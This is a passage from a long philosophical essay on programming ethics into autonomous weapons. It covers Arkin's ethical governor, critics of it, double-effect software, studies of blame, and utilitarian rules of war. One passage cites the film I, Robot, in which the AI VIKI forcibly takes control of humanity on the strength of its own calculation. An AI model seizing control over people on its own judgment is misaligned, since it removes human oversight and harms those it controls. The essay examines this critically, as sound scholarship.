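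In a simulated test, a robotic helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties. Ground forces then found that the bomb had killed two civilians, and the robot detected serious damage to a nearby building. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily and set the maximum at 100.

More important missions can have a lower $a_j$. The test used 0.75 for a mission of middling importance. Suppose $\beta_j - \theta_i$ is 80 for each of several identical accidents. At 0.75, each accident adds 60 points, so the robot loses all its weapons after two. If a more important mission had a value of 0.25, each accident would add 20 points, and the robot would keep some weapons until the sixth. Importance would then count in the robot's favour twice, because it also determines how much harm the governor will accept. The score acts as a penalty, but the robot doesn't include it when deciding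 whether to fire, so the score can only limit the damage from later attacks.

### What critics say about the governor

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics and artificial intelligence, separates two proportionality problems that people often treat as one. The "easy" problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to use lethal force at all. He imagines an attack near a school with 200 children, where good software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50, but this would not show that killing 50 children was justified. He thinks an accountable human commander has to make that judgment.

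The governor can block an attack, so it does return an answer to the hard problem. But the answer comes from the table of limits, and nobody who wrote the table could have known about this particular school. At level 5, the table would permit the attack whether 50 or 200 children died. A specific prohibition on attacks near schools would stop it, if somebody had included one and the school was on the map.

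Sharkey also objects that the governor is only a "back-end system" that depends on other software to identify people, and that no such software exists. The governor can't distinguish a baby from a wounded soldier unless something else has already labelled them. Sharkey overstates his case when he adds that it has no inference engine, because the prototype used a logic interpreter written in Lisp. But that interpreter only works out whether a rule applies to the facts it receives, so it can't protect a farmer whom other software has mislabelled as a combatant.

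Arkin's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* concedes that current technology cannot identify targets accurately enough in most situations. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his research "baby-steps" and says it is far from ready for use. He supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards, but he thinks a ban would be premature.

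Arkin's main defence is that a robot only has to obey the law better than human soldiers do, not perfectly. Soldiers take revenge, panic, and sometimes interpret new information to fit what they already believe, which he says may have led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when a situation is unclear. Our checkpoint weapon can do this when it stands alone, but not when soldiers are standing behind it. A utilitarian is right to compare robots with soldiers, but the comparison requires error rates for both, which a few simulated scenarios with correct labels can't provide.

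Sharkey also objects to words such as "guilt" and "compassion". He compares the guilt score to a thermostat, which switches the heating off when the temperature reaches a set value, and suggests calling the score a "weapons disabler". Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that the robot feels no guilt, but they also claim that a robot that obeys the law exhibits compassion. A politician who read that might well expect more from the machine than a list of rules. The program would work the same way under the plainer name.

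### Who writes the rules?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) calls the comparison with Watt's device misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. But an army also wants to win, and its governor will sometimes prevent an attack that would help. Matthias argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. He also argues that the design treats law and morality as the same thing and leaves no room for conscience or dissent.

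He gave more detail in a German-language interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret and have reason to favour their own side. Nobody outside the project can check whether the code follows the rules. He would want independent designers, democratic control and code that the public can read.

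Arkin's answer to the conflict of interest is that armies have their own reasons to obey the law. He told Communications of the ACM that violations can lead to war crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and make local people more hostile. These incentives are real but weaker when an army expects nobody to find out.

The worry about checking the code is reasonable, and the published outline contains a small example. After the program has tried every position for a weapon, the outline compares the acceptable limit with the *last* carnage figure it calculated, not the lowest. This is probably a slip in a summary. If an engineer copied it literally, the weapon would reject some attacks it should accept. Forgetting to check the prohibitions at each release position would be a worse mistake, because the bomb could then damage the hospital.

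Matthias also told Reisener and Lehr that rules of engagement can contradict each other. He cites rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in a book. One protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, and its wording would cover an airliner. The governor partly resolves this contradiction because a prohibition always overrides a permission or an obligation. The robot therefore holds its fire if the software recognises the aircraft as an airliner. But the protection never applies if the software labels the aircraft as military, so identifying the aircraft correctly matters more than resolving the contradiction.

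The philosopher Ryan Tonkens sympathizes with Arkin's motives and agrees that armies should program any such robots to behave ethically. But he points out that human soldiers would still fight beside them and commit crimes. Even if the robots behaved better than people in some situations, the war as a whole might not be more ethical, and there may be better ways to prevent soldiers' crimes. A utilitarian would judge the robots by their total effect. If they halved the number of wrongful deaths per attack but made attacks so cheap that an army carried out three times as many, wrongful deaths would rise by half. No rule inside the governor could detect this increase, because the governor checks one attack at a time.

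### What Arkin's group has done since

The published tests of the governor and the guilt score were simulations. Arkin received $300,000 from the Army for the original three-year project, less than for any of his earlier defence grants, and told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the military would ever use the result. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a method for rating how ready an autonomous weapon is, legally and ethically. Some of its examples came from work funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Such a rating could help officials decide whether to approve a weapon, but it isn't evidence that the governor works in combat.

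In a published debate about banning autonomous weapons, Arkin also considers them only for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He calls this "bounded morality", meaning that the machine has to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers planned for.

The restriction makes a robot's identification of combatants much more reliable. Suppose a robot labels 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians correctly. In a closed military zone where 99% of the people are combatants, fewer than one in a thousand of those it labels as combatants will be civilians. On an ordinary road where 1% of the people are combatants, about five in six of those it labels as combatants will be civilians.

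## Does maximising welfare permit wrongful killing?

A machine that maximises welfare could kill an innocent person even if its calculations and forecasts were correct. Prohibitions like the governor's would prevent some of these killings. But to decide which prohibitions to write, a programmer needs some account of why the killings would be wrong. Philosophers have proposed several that focus on the people who would be killed.

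### The separateness of persons

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a central computer called VIKI takes control of people by force because it calculates that humanity will otherwise destroy itself. Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, notes that the film gives viewers no reason to doubt the calculation, yet its makers clearly want them to side with the hero who fights the robots. Grau thinks viewers can justify that reaction with an argument from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Applied to killing, it runs roughly as follows:

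1. A person can reasonably accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain to herself, such as a painful operation that gives her ten more healthy years.
2. Utilitarianism makes choices for a whole society in the same way, adding up everyone's gains and losses as if one person experienced them all.
3. But nobody experiences them all, and someone who dies so that others can live gets nothing in return.
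4. So a larger total is not enough to justify killing him.

Grau gives the example of a doctor who kills a healthy but lonely and unhappy person and uses his organs to save five others. If this produced the most happiness, act utilitarianism would require it. Most people think the killing would violate the victim's rights, and Grau thinks it makes no difference whether a human or a robot does it.

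Utilitarians can accept that the victim gets no compensation, but the five people who die if the doctor does nothing get none either. They are separate persons too, and counting each of them equally is one way to respect that. The argument therefore also needs the premise that killing one person is worse than failing to save five. Rights theorists supply it by saying that the victim has a right not to be killed, while the five have no right to his organs. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the fact that people are separate.

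We could instead take the separateness of persons literally and stop adding lives together. At the checkpoint, the weapon would compare the risk to one person with the risk to another. When the chance $p$ of a bomber is 0.7, firing puts each member of the possible family at a 30% risk of death, and disabling the car puts each soldier at a 14% risk. The weapon would fire only if $1-p < 0.2p$, or $p > 0.83$, however many soldiers were behind the barrier. With sixty soldiers, the utilitarian threshold falls to 0.25. At $p = 0.8$, a weapon that didn't add lives would still disable the car, which would lead to almost nine more deaths on average than firing. Many people who condemn the doctor would also find that hard to accept, so they need a view on which the number of lives sometimes matters.

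### An objection that machines escape

The film's hero, Del Spooner, hates robots because one of them rescued him from drowning instead of rescuing a young girl. He had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. A utilitarian robot should have saved the girl only if she had more than about four times as much happiness to lose. If she could expect 75 more years and he could expect 40, she had less than twice as much to lose, unless her years would have been far happier than his.

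Grau suspects that Del objects to the calculation itself rather than to its result. He connects this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought that if the man has to reason both that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". The wider *integrity objection* is that utilitarianism can require people to set aside the commitments that make their lives their own.

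Grau finds this objection powerful against a theory for humans but concedes that it may be weak against one for machines. A human guard at the checkpoint may have to ignore his loyalty to the friends beside him, but a robot has no such attachments unless its designers provide them. Grau even suggests that building a robot with personal projects and then forcing it to override them might be immoral.

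However, the robot's lack of inner conflict does not help the people in the car. Redesigning the robot doesn't change its victims, so Grau concludes that robots should not act as utilitarians towards humans. He is more willing to let robots treat each other this way if they can feel but have no individual identity. Nozick considered a similar position for animals but didn't ultimately accept it.

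The integrity objection may also apply to the people who work with the machine. If an officer has to switch on a weapon that might shoot at his neighbours, the machine's calculation gives no special weight to his own commitments.

### From one principle to seven duties

Anderson and colleagues, who designed JEREMY, reached a similar conclusion after programming it with hedonistic act utilitarianism. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could meet the first three requirements but not the last, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

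They turned to W. D. Ross, whose promise-keeping case came up earlier. Ross listed seven duties:

- keeping promises
- making amends for wrongs
- returning favours
- treating people as they deserve
- doing good
- avoiding harm
- improving oneself

Any of Ross's duties can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. Utilitarianism combines doing good and avoiding harm in one sum, but Ross treats them as separate duties and makes avoiding harm the stronger. If the checkpoint weapon counted the harm it does as twice as important as the harm it fails to prevent, its firing threshold would rise to 0.87. The threshold is the same when an army counts each civilian twice, but this weighting depends on who does the killing, so it would equally protect a soldier in the weapon's line of fire.

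Ross offered only intuition for deciding between conflicting duties. Anderson and colleagues point out that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wrote a program that learns which duty should prevail from cases on which ethicists agree. Its medical version, MedEthEx, advises on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it, and the right answer is to accept his decision. There were three duties and 18 possible cases, and four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest.

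Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such a program can learn only as far as experts agree. That would be a serious limitation in war, because the experts in Statman and colleagues' study disagreed widely about acceptable civilian harm. A utilitarian might also ask why intuition should be the test. Our reluctance to kill one person to save five may come from ordinary life, where anyone who proposes such a killing is probably mistaken or lying about whether it would save five.

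### Killing civilians as a means

The organ case resembles *terror bombing*, in which an army kills civilians so that their government will surrender. Under pure consequentialist control, the checkpoint weapon would likewise shoot a family it had correctly identified as civilians if the fear this caused prevented enough deaths elsewhere.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked this reasoning in *Mr Truman's Degree*, a pamphlet she wrote when Oxford University decided in 1956 to honour Harry Truman, the president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Her argument has three steps:

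1. To choose to kill innocent people as a means to one's ends is always murder.
2. Truman chose to kill many innocent people as a means of making Japan surrender.
3. So the bombings were murder, however many lives they saved.

Anscombe used "innocent" to mean people who were neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight, whether or not they were morally blameless. She granted that the atomic bombs had probably saved a great many lives, given the conditions at the time. But those conditions included the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender, which she considered a large part of the problem. A machine told to choose between the bombs and an invasion would have compared only those two options, without evaluating a negotiated surrender.

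In *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel tried to explain the first step by arguing that hostile treatment of a person has to respond to something about *him*, such as the threat he poses. A soldier can understand why the enemy he is aiming at shoots him. Someone who has to leave one person in a burning building to save several others can also explain that choice to the one he leaves. But a family in Hiroshima is doing nothing that makes them an appropriate target, so a bomber can't offer them a comparable justification for burning them to death to give their government a reason to surrender.

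On Nagel's account, an absolute ban on murder concerns what we do rather than what happens. It forbids us to murder, but it doesn't tell us to minimise the number of murders, since we might then have to commit one to prevent two. An engineer would have to write the ban as a limit on the machine's own acts. If she wrote it as a very large penalty for each murder, whoever committed it, the machine could still murder one family to stop an enemy from murdering two.

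### Forecasts, and the cost of refusing

Utilitarians usually reply first that terror bombing doesn't work well enough to be justified. Suppose a war kills 400 people a day, and a raid that kills 5,000 civilians might end it 30 days sooner. Success would save 12,000 lives, so the raid needs at least a 42% chance of success to save as many people as it kills. If the raid also has a 20% chance of making the enemy fight 30 days longer, it needs at least a 62% chance of success. Armies have seldom had good evidence for such predictions, and Dell and Querubin found that bombing in Vietnam strengthened the insurgents.

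The justification for bombing Hiroshima is disputed on these grounds. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 without the atomic bombs or an invasion, but some historians reject that conclusion. If people who have studied the decision for decades can't agree on what would have happened without the bombs, a machine's estimate shortly before an attack deserves little confidence.

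According to this reply, most terror bombing is wrong because it is likely to fail. In Anscombe's view, that is the wrong reason. If a better forecasting system raised the chance of success in the example to 90%, act utilitarianism would require the raid unless some other option were better.

Some utilitarians accept this and point out that if the raid would certainly end the war, refusing it leads to 7,000 more deaths. Those people are just as innocent, and many would take little comfort in knowing that their side had done no wrong. Anscombe's defenders answer that the commander doesn't murder the people the enemy goes on to kill. The distinction between what he does and what he allows is fair, but it doesn't settle how large a difference in deaths it can outweigh. An absolutist has to say that no difference is large enough to justify the raid.

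### Limits that yield to catastrophe

*Threshold deontology* avoids that conclusion. It forbids killing innocent people even for a better overall outcome, unless the alternative is catastrophic. Nagel thought that the case for breaking such a limit would have to be overwhelmingly weighty and extremely certain, and that someone who broke it might still have done wrong. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer defended an exception for a "supreme emergency". He thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have been defensible when Nazi victory seemed imminent and Britain had no other way to strike back, but not after the danger had passed.

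A person can hold this view without saying exactly what counts as a catastrophe, but a programmer has to choose a number and decide what it measures. The table compares three possible rules for when a machine may kill innocent people. The first requires that the killing save at least 1,000 others, the second that it save at least 1,000 more people than it kills, and the third that it save at least ten people for each person killed.

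| Proposed killing | Save 1,000 | Net gain of 1,000 | Save ten per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, to save 500 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 900 people, to save 1,000 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 100,000 people, to save 500,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The first rule seems the least defensible, because it allows 900 deaths for a net gain of 100 lives but forbids one death for a net gain of 499. The other two are more reasonable, but they give different results for an attack on the scale of Hiroshima. An engineer could get either of them from the penalties described in the last section. A penalty of 1,000 lives for each decision to kill gives the second rule, and a penalty of nine lives for each victim gives the third.

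The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in 2000 that any such line is arbitrary. Under the first rule, the machine must let 999 people die rather than kill one person, but it may kill that person if one more wanders into danger. A commander who wanted the machine to act could send somebody into danger to bring the number to 1,000. Defenders reply that many useful lines are arbitrary, such as the voting age, and that a blurry boundary doesn't make every case unclear. These replies show that the view makes sense, but they don't help the programmer choose between 1,000 and 10,000.

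Uncertainty makes this harder. Suppose killing 100 people has a 1% chance of saving a million. The expected number saved is 10,000, so the killing satisfies all three rules if the machine uses expected values. But in 99 cases out of 100, it would kill 100 people without saving anyone. A programmer following Nagel would need a second number to specify how certain the catastrophe has to be.

### Double effect

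None of these views has yet covered civilians who die because they happen to be near the target, such as families living beside a munitions factory. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible even where causing the same harm intentionally would not be. A pilot who bombs the factory expects some of the families to die, but his attack would succeed even if they were all away, whereas the terror bomber's attack succeeds only if it kills civilians.

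Utilitarians object that the distinction makes no difference to the families, who die either way. Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to be dead, only for their government to believe that they are until the war ends. The bomber could therefore claim that their actual deaths were a side effect. Most defenders of the doctrine think this is an evasion, but they have struggled to state a rule that disallows this excuse without also forbidding the factory raid.

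Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into conditions that software can check. An act is permissible if:

1. it is not an act of a forbidden kind;
2. its good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount;
3. the agent intends only good effects;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not have had to do it, so the act is unavoidable.

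For the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means. In the factory raid, the factory still burns without the statements about the families, so their deaths are a side effect. In the terror raid, the surrender no longer follows once the statements about the victims are gone, so their deaths are a means. This test also avoids Bennett's objection, because the program deletes the statement "the government believes the civilians are dead", which mentions the civilians too.

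The researchers tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing someone in front of it. Each death scored −1, and the program required a net gain above 0.5. It approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the fourth condition. Each simulation took about a second, though the researchers had supplied all the facts.

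### Where the program's verdicts depend on wording

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition of a means is "far from perfect", particularly when the cause and the effect involve the same objects. In the checkpoint example, the result can depend on how the engineer describes the danger, even if the situation is the same. Suppose the car certainly holds a bomber, and the weapon shoots him to save the soldiers. If the engineer has written "the bomber sets off the bomb", deleting him removes the danger, so the soldiers survive anyway and his death counts as a side effect. If she has written "the car explodes when it reaches the checkpoint", deleting him leaves the car and the explosion, so his death counts as a means and the program forbids the shot.

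Double effect is supposed to permit shooting an attacker. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the doctrine to a simulated shooting. Software controlling the guns locks the killer's weapon, then leaves a gun aimed at him unlocked because shooting him would save four police officers. The two proofs took less than a second and about three seconds. In a real shooting, it would be harder to find out what each person with a gun intends, which the software needs to know.

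The program also omits the fifth condition, because it is very difficult to automate reasoning about whether an agent would prefer a different situation. More people could die as a result. In the bus-shelter case, with three civilians behind the bomber's car, a utilitarian weapon would disable the car. The double-effect program would permit that too, but it would also permit shooting the bomber, because saving six soldiers outweighs killing him and the three civilians. The program only permits or forbids acts, so something else must choose among the permitted ones.

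The program also cannot handle uncertainty, as its designers acknowledge, so it cannot represent a 70% chance that a target is a bomber. The doctrine is not much clearer about that case. If the weapon shoots a family it has misidentified as a bomber, it has aimed at the people it kills, yet it would be odd to call their deaths either a side effect or a means.

Finally, the program needs access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. The cars have the same behaviour and utility functions, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intended to kill this one, so only the other complies with double effect. A utility function doesn't reveal an intention, because an agent may value something, such as winning a million dollars, without intending to achieve it. They conclude that nobody could verify a black-box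 system in this way. Its users could ask it what it intends, but they would have to trust the answer.

### Three theories on one drone

Bonnemains and colleagues compared utilitarian, duty-based and double-effect models on a dilemma they invented. A drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important allied ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, another missile heads for a place close to civilians. The drone can block that missile by putting itself in the way, but then it can't destroy the launcher.

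A utilitarian model compares outcomes, while a duty-based model classifies acts by kind. A double-effect model does both and also checks whether the harm serves as a means. The researchers used differences between the three models' judgements to find where personal opinion had entered the models. For example, a utilitarian comparison requires someone to decide whether protecting a factory can outweigh protecting civilians, and by how much. Formalising the theory doesn't remove that choice, but it makes it easier to find.

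This also led them to question the claim that a military robot could be "more ethical" than a soldier. They think the claim assumes that all ethical considerations fit on a single scale, which is seldom true in practice. Arkin could reply that some comparisons don't need a single scale. A robot that commits fewer war crimes of every kind than a soldier, and is no worse in any other respect, has done better on any reasonable scale.

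### How people judge a machine that kills

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite a large study of trolley problems in defence of double effect. People's choices in the study fitted the doctrine whatever their ethical views or background. Such evidence shows which principles people already use, though it can't establish that an act is right. A utilitarian has a separate reason to care about it, since fear and resentment of a weapon are bad consequences.

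People don't always judge robots by the same standards as humans. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a dilemma in which a human or robot can sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed a human more for acting and a robot more for failing to act. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports more than 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

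Malle and colleagues studied the question in a military setting in *AI in the Sky* (2019). In three surveys, participants read about an artificial intelligence, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot that could launch a missile at a terrorist compound. The strike would risk a child's life, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone.

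Those participants applied the same norms to the machines as to the pilot, but blamed the machines and the pilot differently depending on whether they launched or cancelled the strike. The researchers think this is because people see a pilot as part of a social structure. A pilot can justify himself by pointing to his superiors or his duty, for example, and people less readily accept that kind of justification for a machine. A later summary, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), adds that people can imagine being the human in that situation but not the machine. It recommends that machines explain their decisions.

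The finding about shared norms leaves out nearly half of the respondents, who were not comfortable judging the drone. Those who were comfortable may be unusually willing to treat a machine like a person. If the others had answered, the norms might have looked less alike.

Later experiments don't all find a difference in blame between humans and machines. *Who’s to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed both humans and autonomous machines for breaking norms. When people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less. If a checkpoint weapon shares the decision with an officer, people who blame the weapon might therefore blame the officer less. These studies did not repeat the missile dilemma, so they don't refute the earlier result, but they suggest that it may depend on the scenario.

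People don't always want robots to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about a rescue after an accident. In some, people judged a robot more favourably if it saved one innocent victim than if it saved the two people who had caused the accident. Unlike in the usual trolley problem, the robot couldn't avoid responsibility by doing nothing. The preference for saving the innocent resembles the idea of liability in war, which a hedonistic sum can't represent.

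In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across a series of studies that people disliked letting machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because machines lack a complete mind. Someone can consistently think that a robot ought to save four people rather than one and that nobody should have given it the choice. All this research used imaginary cases, and people who live near a real checkpoint may react differently.

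### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned a similar discomfort into an argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They first considered the view that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, so no program could reproduce it. But they also wanted an objection that would still apply to a machine that always picked the right target. It goes roughly like this:

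1. When someone kills in war, it matters morally that he does so for the right reasons, such as to protect people from the person he kills.
2. A machine can't act for the right reasons, because it has no beliefs and desires of the relevant kind, or can't appreciate moral reasons as reasons.
3. So something is morally wrong when a machine makes the decision to kill, even if a good soldier would have made the same one.

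They support the first step with the example of a soldier who has no moral feelings and simply wants to kill, but obeys every law of war. Many people would be reluctant to send him into battle, even if he never killed anyone he shouldn't.

One reply is that we distrust such a soldier because he might stop obeying the law. The example excludes that possibility, but we may still be reacting to it. Another reply is that we can judge the act separately from the person. If he shoots a bomber who is about to kill six people, we may think badly of him and still think somebody should have fired. The six people would surely prefer a soldier with bad motives to one who missed.

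We can also look for the reasons in the person who uses the weapon. A guided missile has no reasons of its own, and we judge the person who launches it. The same could be true of an autonomous weapon whose commander knows what it will attack. This works less well when he activates it hours beforehand and doesn't know who will drive up to the checkpoint. He may then have good reasons to use the weapon but no reason to kill the particular driver who arrives.

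Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't count against utilitarianism in particular, because its second step applies to a machine whatever rule it follows. A machine that obeyed the Geneva Conventions, Ross's seven duties, or whatever it had learned from examples would lack the right reasons just as much as one that added up pleasure and pain. The argument would be most damaging to double effect, which makes intention a condition of permissible killing. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program, the machine "intends" to save two people once it can derive that intention from its belief that it ought to. If Purves and colleagues are right, this is only a label in a proof, and no machine could meet the third condition however carefully engineers wrote the other four. An act utilitarian has the least reason to worry, because they judge the shot by its consequences, whatever the motives behind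 it.

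## Would a utilitarian want a machine that decides this way?

An act utilitarian judges a weapon's shots by their consequences, and must judge the choice of its program the same way. Suppose an engineer is equipping a thousand checkpoints. She can install a program that calculates expected welfare for each car, or one that follows a fixed rule. If the rule would lead to fewer deaths over the years, act utilitarianism requires her to install it, even though it will sometimes produce a worse act than the calculation would have. Total welfare is still her criterion of rightness, but the weapon uses a different decision procedure.

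### Rules for armies

Utilitarians made a similar argument about human soldiers long before anyone proposed an ethical governor. In *War and Massacre* (1972), Nagel argued that the validity of limits on war doesn't depend simply on their usefulness. Two utilitarians replied in the same issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*.

Brandt (1972), in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war*, agreed with Nagel that soldiers must treat some acts as out of bounds. But he thought that the justification for such a rule is the long-run good that comes from armies accepting and enforcing it. To find the best rules, he asked what rational, impartial people would choose if they expected their nations to fight some day but didn't know which side would be stronger. He assumed that no government in a serious war would accept defeat for the sake of a rule, so he sorted humanitarian limits by their military cost:

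- Some cost nothing, such as a ban on murdering prisoners or abusing civilians in occupied territory.
- Some might cost victory, such as limits on bombing. An attack has to raise the probability of victory by enough that this increase, multiplied by the value of victory to everyone concerned, exceeds the expected harm to both sides.
- Some cost an army extra casualties without putting victory at risk.

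The test for bombing is itself a calculation. If victory would save 100,000 lives and a raid raises the chance of victory by one percentage point, the raid must kill fewer than 1,000 people to pass. A weapon that followed Brandt's rules might therefore still need to estimate the value of victory.

Brandt thought officers in the field should follow simple rules instead of doing such calculations. In a lecture at West Point, printed in Rains and McRee's *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (1980), he argued that a commander can hardly know decision theory, or weigh long-run benefits and harms in the heat of combat. He wanted specialists in warfare to help write a book of rules for officers. His example, taken from the US Army's manual, was a rule against using an atomic weapon that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He insisted that the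 book's writers count everyone equally, including enemy soldiers, who he said have as much right to life as American ones.

A machine can use decision theory in the heat of combat, so part of this argument doesn't apply to it. But computing faster doesn't let it predict what a shooting will lead to over the next ten years.

The blog post *Brandt and Who's Responsible for War* (2008) objects that Brandt ignores which side is the wrongful aggressor. The distinction matters morally, but a rule that gave more freedom to the innocent side would restrain very few armies, since both sides would claim to be innocent.

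The other reply came from R. M. Hare, whom the Japanese had captured at Singapore in 1942, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, Hare (1972) argued that act utilitarianism and a rule utilitarianism with very specific rules lead to the same acts in practice. If a rule can include every relevant detail of a case, the best rule for that case is to do the best act. General rules, such as "never kill prisoners", are useful because teachers and officers can instil them as habits, which soldiers need when they are too frightened or hurried to think.

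In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare illustrated these two levels with an archangel and a "prole". The archangel has superhuman knowledge, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, so he can work out the best act every time. The prole has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and should keep to the rules he has learned. Most people are somewhere in between. An autonomous weapon has the archangel's speed and lack of fear, but it may know less about the people in front of it than an ordinary sentry. A two-level utilitarian would therefore leave the archangel's kind of thinking to people at headquarters, who have months to decide and can consult records, and would give the weapon the rules they arrive at.

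### Is civilian immunity only a convention?

George Mavrodes argued in 1975 that the ban on targeting civilians is part of a convention. He imagined nations settling disputes by single combat between champions. If such a practice existed, people would have a strong moral reason to follow it, because it would spare nearly everyone. Civilian immunity is a less ambitious version, which replaces unlimited war with a less destructive kind. Like the duty to drive on a particular side of the road, the obligation exists only where others follow the convention.

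On this view, an army's duty to spare civilians could weaken or disappear if the enemy stopped sparing them. An engineer could write that condition into a weapon, but the weapon would then have to distinguish a deliberate breach from an accident. Suppose two armies have such weapons, and each army's weapons have a 5% chance every month of mistaking an accident for a breach. There is a 71% chance that at least one army's weapons drop the rule within a year, and the other army would then have a real breach to respond to.

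Nathanson (2010), in *Is noncombatant immunity a “mere” convention?*, also bases civilian immunity on its role in reducing the suffering of war, but denies that this makes it a mere convention. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if people accepted a rule, so a rule can be the right one before anybody follows it. Brandt similarly held in his West Point lecture that utilitarian rules can bind a nation even if other nations ignore them. The obligation would still depend on its effects. If an enemy used one side's restraint to win and then massacre civilians, a utilitarian would have to reconsider the rule.

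William Shaw also disagrees with Mavrodes on this point. He argues that utilitarianism strongly endorses the accepted rules of war and gives them their most plausible moral basis. In a review of Shaw's 2016 book *Utilitarianism and the Ethics of War*, published under the same title, Fotion quotes him as wanting civilian immunity to be a "firm, virtually absolute part" of soldiers' intuitive moral code. Shaw's reasons are that soldiers who make exceptions gradually weaken their own character, and that others copy them, sometimes with worse information. A machine has no character to weaken, and its program can make one exception without becoming more likely to make another. But enemy soldiers can still copy what they see the machine do.

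Michael Walzer complained that utilitarianism lacks "creative power" on the rules of war, because it only confirms armies' existing customs or recommends overriding them. Autonomous weapons are a fair test of that complaint, since armies have few settled customs for them. A utilitarian would have to work out a new rule, and could do so by comparing how many people would die under each possible rule.

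### Is it irrational to follow the rule?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave the act utilitarian's reply in 1956. He argued that if the only point of a rule is to do good, then following it when breaking it would do more good is "rule worship". A rule utilitarian might add an exception for the case, but the same reasoning would justify an exception whenever breaking the rule would do more good. The rule would eventually become "do whatever does the most good", which is act utilitarianism.

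Smart's reply is convincing if somebody knows that breaking the rule would do more good, but a weapon can only estimate this. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 encounters it estimates that breaking the rule would be better. It is right eight times, saving five lives each time, or 40 in total. It is wrong 12 times, losing four lives each time, or 48 in total. Always following the rule would save eight more lives than allowing the exceptions. If the weapon were right in ten of the 20 cases, the exceptions would save ten lives overall. Whether to allow them therefore depends on how good the estimates are.

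A soldier may still face a case where the loss from following a rule is obvious. Barnes, in *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian*, says that a utilitarian officer should sometimes accept that loss. Barnes, a US Army officer, borrows Peter Railton's idea that a person can aim to live the life that does the most good without calculating for every decision. Such a person needs commitments firm enough to keep in some cases where keeping them does slightly less good. In one of Barnes's cases, a squad could find a bomb in a schoolyard by torturing a prisoner. The officer refuses, although the bomb will kill ten children and cause four casualties in the squad.

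The argument from sturdy commitments is weaker for machines. People can't suspend a firm disposition and then recover it intact, but an engineer can add an exception to a program and leave the rest unchanged. An engineer who foresees a clear exception should write it into the rule, but she has much less reason to let the weapon find exceptions itself.

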